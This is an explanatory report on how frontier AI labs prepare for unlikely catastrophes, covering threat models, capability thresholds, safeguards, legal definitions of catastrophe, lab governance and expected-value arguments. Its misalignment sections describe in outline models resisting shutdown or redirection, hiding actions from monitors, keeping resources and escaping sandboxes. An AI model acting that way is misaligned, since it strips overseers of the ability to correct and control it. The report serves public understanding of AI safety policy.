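# How AI labs respond to unlikely catastrophes: preparedness programmes and alignment research

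## What counts as a catastrophe, and the two responses to it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use preparedness programmes and alignment research to guard against disasters that no AI model has caused so far and that may never happen. Preparedness means foreseeing severe harms, measuring whether a model has abilities that could lead to them, and deciding which safeguards the company needs before it releases the model. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or smaller once a model has the ability to contribute to it, such as a filter on its answers or a monitor that watches its actions and can stop them. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, and alignment researchers try to measure and increase it.

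Preparedness programmes and alignment research both deal with low-probability, high-impact risks, meaning events that people judge unlikely in a given period but that would cause very great harm. Forecasters disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and labs have to decide whether to release each new model without waiting for them to agree.

### Routes to severe harm

Labs reason about danger using threat models. A threat model describes a causal path from something an AI model can do to a severe harm, in enough detail to assess whether each step would work.

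Most of the paths to catastrophe that have been worked out in detail involve misuse, in which a person deliberately causes harm with a model's help. The main concern is uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with the model than without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, describes a milder and a graver version of the biological and chemical path. In the milder version, the model gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. OpenAI expects more frequent attacks by non-state groups as a result. In the graver version, either an expert uses the model to develop a new agent comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class, or the model, connected to laboratory equipment, completes the whole process of making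 a threat without a human. OpenAI puts the possible toll of such an agent in the millions.

A criminal group can run only as many cyber operations as its skilled people have time for. The path to a cyber catastrophe starts with a model that removes this limit by carrying out whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. At the next level, a model finds unknown flaws in many hardened systems and writes working exploits for them unaided, which could expose military and industrial systems to a single attacker. No such catastrophe has happened, but in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached this second level, given the right tools and access.

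Misalignment is a model's pursuit of something its developers and users did not intend. Labs fear it could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Google DeepMind (2025) widened its rules to cover misaligned models that might resist their operators' attempts to redirect or switch them off. To cause severe harm this way, a single model would have to have an aim that conflicts with its operators' aims, work for long stretches without direction, hide what it is doing from the people and programs that monitor it, and keep its resources when someone tries to take them away. This route to catastrophe has the least settled threat model. OpenAI lists most of these abilities as subjects for further research because it does not think it can yet measure them rigorously or trace a full path from them to harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which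 covers the company's legal duties, includes a scale for loss of control, but OpenAI calls that scale exploratory except where it concerns self-improvement.

Automated AI research is another route to catastrophe. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its successor arrives sooner and may be an even better researcher. OpenAI's marker for this is one model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks), sustained for several months. The danger is indirect, since new abilities could appear faster than people could find the risks in them, and humans might lose control of the system.

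These routes overlap. Skill at breaking into computers makes a model useful to a thief, and it would also let a misaligned model get past the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and the monitoring that its developer relies on to catch every other problem. OpenAI makes this point about its own infrastructure.

The list of routes also changes over time. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, it listed individualised persuasion first among four categories of catastrophic risk. The company then ran a public contest for overlooked dangers, and roughly 70% of the entrants stressed that its models could make malicious people more persuasive. Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI neither tracks persuasion as a category nor marks it for research. Persuasion returned in 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's governance document, where the company admits that it is still at an early stage of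 working out how to assess it. A lab's choice of risks to prepare for depends partly on what it believes it can measure and partly on what lawmakers require.

### How large is "severe"?

Severe harm, or catastrophic harm, means harm above a stated size. The size depends heavily on whose document one opens.

California wrote a definition of catastrophe into law with SB 53 in September 2025; AGORA keeps an archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which covers these risks in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

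| Document | Harm to people | Harm in money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No single-incident condition |
| SB 53, California (AGORA) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident, involving one of three listed kinds of model conduct |
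| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident |
| RAISE Act, New York (New York State Senate) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Code of Practice, EU (European Commission) | Each signatory sets and justifies its own risk tiers | As for harm to people | Applies to the most advanced general-purpose models |

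Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for monetary damage. A chemical attack that killed 300 people with a model's expert help would be a catastrophe under California's definition but not severe harm under OpenAI's. OpenAI says the high threshold gives the worst outcomes attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the governance document as an application of that framework to legal requirements, so the company now uses both definitions.

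The gap between definitions affects every quoted probability. All else equal, the events that kill more than 50 people include all those that kill thousands, so the chance of a catastrophe on the lower definition is at least as high and probably much higher. Two forecasters could put the chance of "an AI catastrophe" at 10% and 1% and disagree only about what the word means. The gap also affects reporting duties. Whatever its internal rules count as severe, a developer has 15 days under SB 53, and 72 hours in New York, to report a harm that results from a catastrophic risk.

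The two state laws set a lower threshold for harm but cover fewer kinds of it. Both cover a model that gives expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Read literally, that condition excludes a cyberattack that a criminal gang closely directs while the model does the technical work, which is one of the main cases OpenAI prepares for. Neither law has a separate category for runaway AI research, and neither counts harm that builds up over many small incidents.

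Legislators reached the figure of 50 through revision. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's original act also used 100 before amendments matched it to California's number, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). OpenAI has changed its threshold too. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals" harmed or killed, and expressly included human extinction. The threshold may change again, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the whole document.

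Europe's approach is harder to compare with the others. Each signatory of the code describes and justifies its own tiers of risk, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* quotes the Commission's examples of systemic risk, which include easier access to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control, but also risks to fundamental rights, which a count of deaths doesn't measure.

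### Where each programme acts

All these definitions concern the severity of a harm, but risk also depends on its probability. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act gives the usual definition of risk as the combination of the two. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills 10,000 people comes to ten expected deaths a year, the same as an event that kills ten people every year. This doesn't settle whether a lab should treat the two alike. The American laws refer to probability by covering "foreseeable and material" risks, but they don't give a number for it.

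It helps to break the probability of a severe harm from a given model into steps:

P(severe harm) = P(the model is capable of it) × P(someone attempts it, given the capability) × P(safeguards fail, given an attempt) × P(the damage reaches severe size, given that they fail)

For misuse, the "someone" is a person. For misalignment it is the model itself.

Preparedness teams estimate the capability term, but measuring a model's capabilities doesn't make it less dangerous. The risk falls when the lab does what its rules require after the test, which is mostly to add safeguards that act on the third term, or to hold the model back. In the misalignment case, alignment research acts on the second term, the chance that the model attempts the harm on its own account. It only partly addresses misuse. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that faithfully carried out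 whatever its user intended would also help a user who wanted to poison people, so the developer's intentions have to prevail over the user's in such cases.

The terms also depend on each other. A model skilled enough to cause a cyber catastrophe may also be skilled enough to defeat its safeguards, so engineers cannot assume that a failure rate measured on a weaker model still applies. The decision to release a model depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place.

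In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and gives alignment more weight later, as the model gains wider access. OpenAI is thus acknowledging that it does not know the second term to be small.

### Origins

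Formal preparedness rules are only a few years old. The idea of a "responsible scaling policy", under which a lab ties its safeguards to what its models can do, came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as OpenAI acknowledges. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023. In October 2023 OpenAI announced the Preparedness team, under Aleksander Mądry, to add to its existing safety and alignment work. That December Mądry told a US Senate forum that he wanted to take the discussion of catastrophic risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). He also said that part of the team would look for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had yet thought to track. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, rules that link levels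 of capability to safeguards and decisions.

### A harm with no frequency

Mądry's ambition is hard to achieve because AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of one. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the probability of a house fire by dividing the number of fires last year by the number of houses.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, three years would still pass without one about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If it were 0.1% a year, the figure would be 99.7%. Three years without a catastrophe, roughly the period since Anthropic's first policy, are therefore little help in distinguishing between these two risks, although one is fifty times the other. The models also change from year to year. Those of 2023 could not do what Astra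 does, so their record is little evidence about Astra's safety. Effective safeguards would also produce a clean record, so it is hard to tell whether people averted a danger or there was none.

OpenAI says in a footnote to its rules that experience with earlier releases is an important guide to existing risks, but that a lab may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Someone still has to decide how strong those safeguards should be and how much delay and expense they justify. Because such harms have no past frequency to go on, the labs and their critics draw on written rules, theoretical arguments, forecasts, tests of capability, experiments on alignment, the statistics of rare failures, and the record of smaller incidents and past release decisions.

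## What preparedness teams do and the rules they follow

Safety frameworks are the fullest public account of how AI labs plan to move from concern about an unlikely disaster to a decision on whether to release a product, though readers can't tell from a framework alone whether a lab will keep its promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every step of that process. Biological weapons are a good example because OpenAI uses them to explain how its testing works.

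### Choosing which risks to track

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The company does not go through them one by one for biology, so the answers in the right-hand column below are filled in from its threat model.

| Criterion | What OpenAI asks | The answer for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can anyone identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm? | A model coaches someone through making and releasing a pathogen |
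| Measurable | Can testers build evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm? | Experts can write test questions for each stage of making a weapon |
| Severe | Would the harm reach the size that OpenAI calls severe? | A new agent could kill millions |
| Net new | Was the outcome out of reach, at that scale or cost or for that kind of attacker, without frontier AI? | A novice with the tools of 2021 had no expert to ask |
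| Instantaneous or irremediable | Would people feel the harm at once, or be unable to stop it once it began? | Society has few defences against a deadly agent that spreads easily |

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so even a very grave one can fail to qualify. OpenAI took nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list in 2025. Its reasons were that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that a bomb-maker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and that no company can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Nuclear risk is now a "research category". OpenAI works on threat models and tests for these categories but has not set thresholds that would hold up a release.

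The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that people could still reverse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the five criteria as signs that the company has to prepare for a risk in advance. The exclusion makes sense on that view, because a company can respond to a slow harm as it appears. This reasoning is weakest in assuming that someone will notice the harm and act on it.

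For its "net new" test, OpenAI compares a model with a baseline, and it gives the tools available in 2021 as an example. For biology, it specifies that year in the threshold. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the best one already on the market, every release could add a little danger without any one of them appearing to add much.

### From threat model to threshold

OpenAI's staff write a threat model for each tracked category and derive two thresholds from it. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the danger from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches the Critical threshold when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it could help a novice make a known weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert make a new one or could make a weapon without human help. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee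 of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves the threat models.

If a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI has to secure it against theft and add safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, because a spy could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it might cause harm on its own, even if it is never released. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

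The requirements for a model that reaches High vary by category. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally, because it might be able to break out of the systems that contain it. A model that is High in self-improvement needs only the security controls.

### Testing

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests any agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that is a substantial advance, even if only OpenAI staff will use it. A change to an existing model can also trigger new tests. For example, if OpenAI let customers train a model further on their own data, its earlier conclusions about that model might no longer hold.

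Automated tests come first. Each has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The biological tests cover five stages that OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures and check whether the model can use tools, for instance to order materials online.

Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They use its highest settings and the best available supporting software. They also test a version that almost never refuses, because they want to know what an attacker could get out of the model after defeating its refusals. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better way to use the model after its release.

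If the automated scores leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study with human participants or an assessment by outside specialists. It then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The scores alone do not decide the result, because OpenAI asks the group to weigh all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests.

### Safeguards and the final decision

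If the group finds that a new model could guide a novice in making a biological weapon, OpenAI's staff list the ways this could happen under the planned release and match each with a safeguard. For each safeguard, they choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach.

Preparedness teams can argue that users will be unable to get dangerous help, because the model refuses or because its developers filtered the knowledge out of its training data. They can argue that monitors will catch an attacker before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Or they can limit access to people the company trusts. For biology, these would probably work best together, with refusals for the public, monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions, and fuller answers for vetted virologists.

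Testers gather evidence for these claims by trying to break the safeguards. They can record how much effort it takes to get past the refusals, how many accounts they can open before anyone notices, and how quickly staff fix a known weakness. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, a method it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question on a fixed test may still answer when an attacker rewords one.

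OpenAI can use evidence of alignment to show that a model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative, such as evidence that it has good values or reliably follows instructions. It can also argue that the model is incapable of acting alone, that overseers would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could use to do damage. The company could therefore in principle approve a model whose alignment it doubts, provided it trusts the oversight and the restrictions.

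All this goes into a Safeguards Report, which includes an assessment of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group taking part. OpenAI's board oversees the leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. An employee who thinks a release is reckless can raise a concern through an official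 channel, and the advisory group can agree, but only the board can overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead.

### A standard without a number

This process leads to one judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI never says how small that risk must be, and it doesn't attach a probability to the High or Critical thresholds or to the residual risk that its leaders may accept.

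Members of the advisory group must use their own judgment to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Two members could read the same report on biological safeguards and estimate the risk very differently. One might believe the release adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, while the other puts the chance at 1 in 100,000. Both could say in good faith that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, even though their estimates of expected deaths differ by a factor of 100.

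Tying the rules to capability does have an advantage. Nobody knows how many people would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and OpenAI's rules don't depend on that number. They require safeguards once a model is able to help a novice. A rule that waited for a reliable estimate of the probability might never take effect. The disadvantage is that OpenAI has no fixed point for judging when its safeguards are too weak or when their drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

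### Rules that the models overtook

In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had one. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. But it was still using the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published the rewrite, so the 2025 text remains its public standard.

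In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that frameworks of this kind had focused mainly on releasing finished models, and that labs now needed tools for developing and testing them safely, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. His criticism is fair for the High level, where most of the safeguards take effect at release, but less fair for the Critical level, which already covers development. Altman said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

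OpenAI's November account of its practice follows the same idea. It covers the stages of a model's life in order: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. The 2025 framework alone therefore gives an incomplete picture of what the company says it does now.

### Who does the work

The Preparedness team began under Mądry. OpenAI hired the team's most recent leader, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, and he led it for about five months. He now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.

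The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work on biological, cyber and other risks to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for each area all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both sides agree that separate people now lead the work on each risk, but disagree about whether to call the result a team.

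The case for spreading the work is that specialists who sit with the engineers see problems earlier and can get them fixed, while a central risk team's warnings can end up ignored. The drawback is that no single group now oversees all the risks. A model that is good at hacking could defeat the monitoring that the biology specialists rely on, and someone has to be responsible for noticing. Outsiders could also hold a named team to account, but OpenAI has not said who inside its product teams now makes the decisions.

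OpenAI's record lends some support to the critics. The Next Web counts Preparedness as the third safety group the company has disbanded, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Jan Leike, who ran superalignment until he left in 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". But OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because of its cyber capabilities, after the reported break-up, so somebody was still applying the rules. This is only one case, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

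### How other labs' rules compare

The big labs borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria, and that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble those in Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally worked much like OpenAI's framework. It defined AI Safety Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic also pledged to pause if the safeguards were not ready. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the unconditional pledge and made risk reports central, publishing in them its own assessment of the danger from its models. Readers now learn more about Anthropic's reasoning but have less of a fixed rule to hold the company to.

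Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework stayed closer to the original design in its 2025 version. It sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and for misalignment, and the company tests models for early signs that they are approaching one. Meta's 2025 framework starts from the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, and requires Meta to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one. xAI's 2025 rules promised that its model would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That figure limits how often the model fails to refuse, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on many other factors.

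Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve AI companies' safety frameworks (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Most of the graders worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

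The graders also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Companies could therefore do much better by adopting practices already in use elsewhere.

| Area | Best of all companies combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 54% | 21% |
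| Identification (finding the risks) | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation (setting limits and measuring against them) | 39% | 17% |

Companies got some of their lowest scores on the things that matter most when a harm has never happened before. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, although Mądry had told the Senate in 2023 that part of his team would do this. None reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, so OpenAI is typical of the industry in not giving a number. Plans for dealing with loss of control mostly described research that still has to be done.

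Independent checks were weak too. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive role similar to a chief risk officer's, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without explaining why.

The graders checked only whether a commitment was on paper, not whether it was any good or whether the company kept it. A careful lab with a thin document would score badly. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, was also the standard's lead author. Aviation had decades of crashes to learn from before it arrived at its rules. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the top score went to a policy no longer in force.

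Vague wording also has legal consequences. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could recognise when a lab has broken a promise to pause at a defined point, but a lab can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" pausing. The law may therefore give companies a reason to promise less.

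### What a rival's model does to the rules

OpenAI has a clause on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. The reasoning is that if another company releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons, and does little to stop them, attackers will use that model. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent far fewer attacks, but would still cost it money and annoy legitimate biologists.

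The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must say publicly that it is doing so. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

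Announcing the change would at least let outsiders object. But the requirement to stay ahead of the rival only requires OpenAI to have better safeguards than the least careful company with a comparable model. If that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be ahead. Other labs can reason in the same way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI also sets its baselines inconsistently. It measures a model's biological danger against the world of 2021, so that gradual increases don't go unnoticed, but lets the strength of its safeguards depend on what rivals are doing today.

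Anthropic faced the same problem with its pledge to pause. A lab that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, and the world may be no safer. Since February 2026, Anthropic's willingness to pause has depended partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again set out his objections to pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He also thinks a leading company can improve practices at other companies, because rival labs become more interested in adopting a safety practice when recruits tell them they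 chose Anthropic for it.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the argument about authoritarian states only counts against a pause that excludes them. He wants Amodei to say whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. He also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it could no longer build AI safely, and its remaining promise to stop depends on finding that out. He argues, too, that a lab that stays ahead to set an example speeds up everyone else. Amodei concedes this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

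### Proposals for shared limits

Both companies now want rules that would bind their rivals too. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human ability, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They also want every lab to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They point to September, when OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other labs held themselves to similar standards.

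The proposal builds on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To place the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the right piece a probability of 1/8 every time has a perplexity of 8, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely options.

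Unlike the Preparedness Framework, this approach would have testers assess how capable a model is in general, as well as whether it can help with a particular weapon. That could catch dangers nobody has thought of, which the existing frameworks handle badly. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki accepts that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores.

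OpenAI wants the first threshold to be based on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where that threshold should be, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

Amodei's essay, published the same day, gives governments a much larger role. He wants a law requiring labs to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, and letting the authorities block a model. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and independent evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. His last principle, which is close to OpenAI's second, would let the authorities stop training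 or deployment if capabilities pass a set limit and safeguards have not kept up.

Anthropic has started doing some of this alone. It has postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it plans to test a 14-day waiting period, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the minimum wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution a lab will accept when its competitors must do the same.

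Critics doubt that even the legal version would be enough. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but thinks a lab could easily write a report that satisfied the auditors and revealed little. He points out that Anthropic already keeps a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its scaling policy. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, rejects pacing altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Their ban would take the decision away from the labs, but someone would still have to define and measure the point at which a model becomes too powerful.

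## Arguments about how much an unlikely catastrophe should count

A lab that promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk still has to decide when further safety measures stop being worthwhile. Economists, philosophers and industrial regulators have argued about such decisions for decades, mostly with other dangers in mind. Their arguments are theoretical, so they show what follows from a risk estimate but can't provide one.

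### Expected value

These arguments usually start from expected value, which is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, even though nobody dies in nearly every year.

Suppose a safeguard would halve this risk for $8 billion a year. To compare that cost with lives, a lab needs a price for preventing one death. US agencies use about $10 million, according to the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

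| Yearly chance of a million deaths | Expected deaths a year | Yearly value of halving the risk | Worth $8 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $50 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $5 billion | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $500 million | No |

The safeguard is worth its cost if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 625. A lab can therefore decide without an exact probability, as long as it is confident enough that the chance is above or below that threshold. It may lack even that confidence when experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100.

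### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones applies the same reasoning to human extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, that could justify spending 5–10% of income every year, provided the spending is effective.

His model adds assumptions about how well it works. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. Extinction then either happens or doesn't, and the risk is over. Spending an amount x changes the risk δ as follows:

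δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Returns diminish because each extra dollar acts only on the removable risk that is left. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values the person's remaining life at 180 years of consumption and gives no weight to future generations.

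On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending is worthwhile because, by Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1%, the first dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth, and it would be best to spend nothing. By the same approximation, the break-even risk is about a third of 1%.

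| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

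Jones's analysis is weakest on the effectiveness of the spending, because nobody has data on how much extinction risk a billion dollars of alignment research removes. He therefore tried values across almost the whole possible range. He also assumes that someone will build advanced AI. In earlier work he had asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth, and found that it could be fairly large if AI also made people live longer.

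Jones's model describes what a whole society should spend. A lab that delays a release bears the expense of the delay, but nearly all the people the delay protects are outside the lab. Jones points to "huge externalities" in what the labs do, meaning harms that fall on others, so a lab that followed its own interests would spend less than his model recommends.

### Fat tails and future people

A single death toll, such as a million, doesn't show the range of disasters that could happen. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster ten times less likely, disasters that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people contribute as many expected deaths as those that kill between 1 million and 10 million. If the probability falls only fivefold at each step, each tenfold range contributes twice as many expected deaths as the one below it, and most of the expected deaths come from disasters larger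 than any on record. Statisticians say that losses like these have a fat tail, and a lab that learned only from small incidents would miss most of the risk.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in the context of climate change that people estimating the range of possible outcomes from limited data should give extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve would. Under some standard economic assumptions, the expected loss is then infinite. Economists have to impose a cap to get a finite answer, and the answer depends on the cap they choose.

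A catastrophe can kill at most the 8 billion people now alive, but some philosophers think that number far understates what could be lost. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. If only the living count, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought the difference was much greater, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would also prevent all future lives.

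Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord argue that preventing human extinction deserves special priority. Ord stresses that trillions of people may live in the future. If one trillion lives are at stake, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion has the same expected value as saving 1,000 people for certain.

People who give no weight to future generations may still care more about one large disaster than about many small ones. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It wants companies to allow for this when they decide how much to spend on safety.

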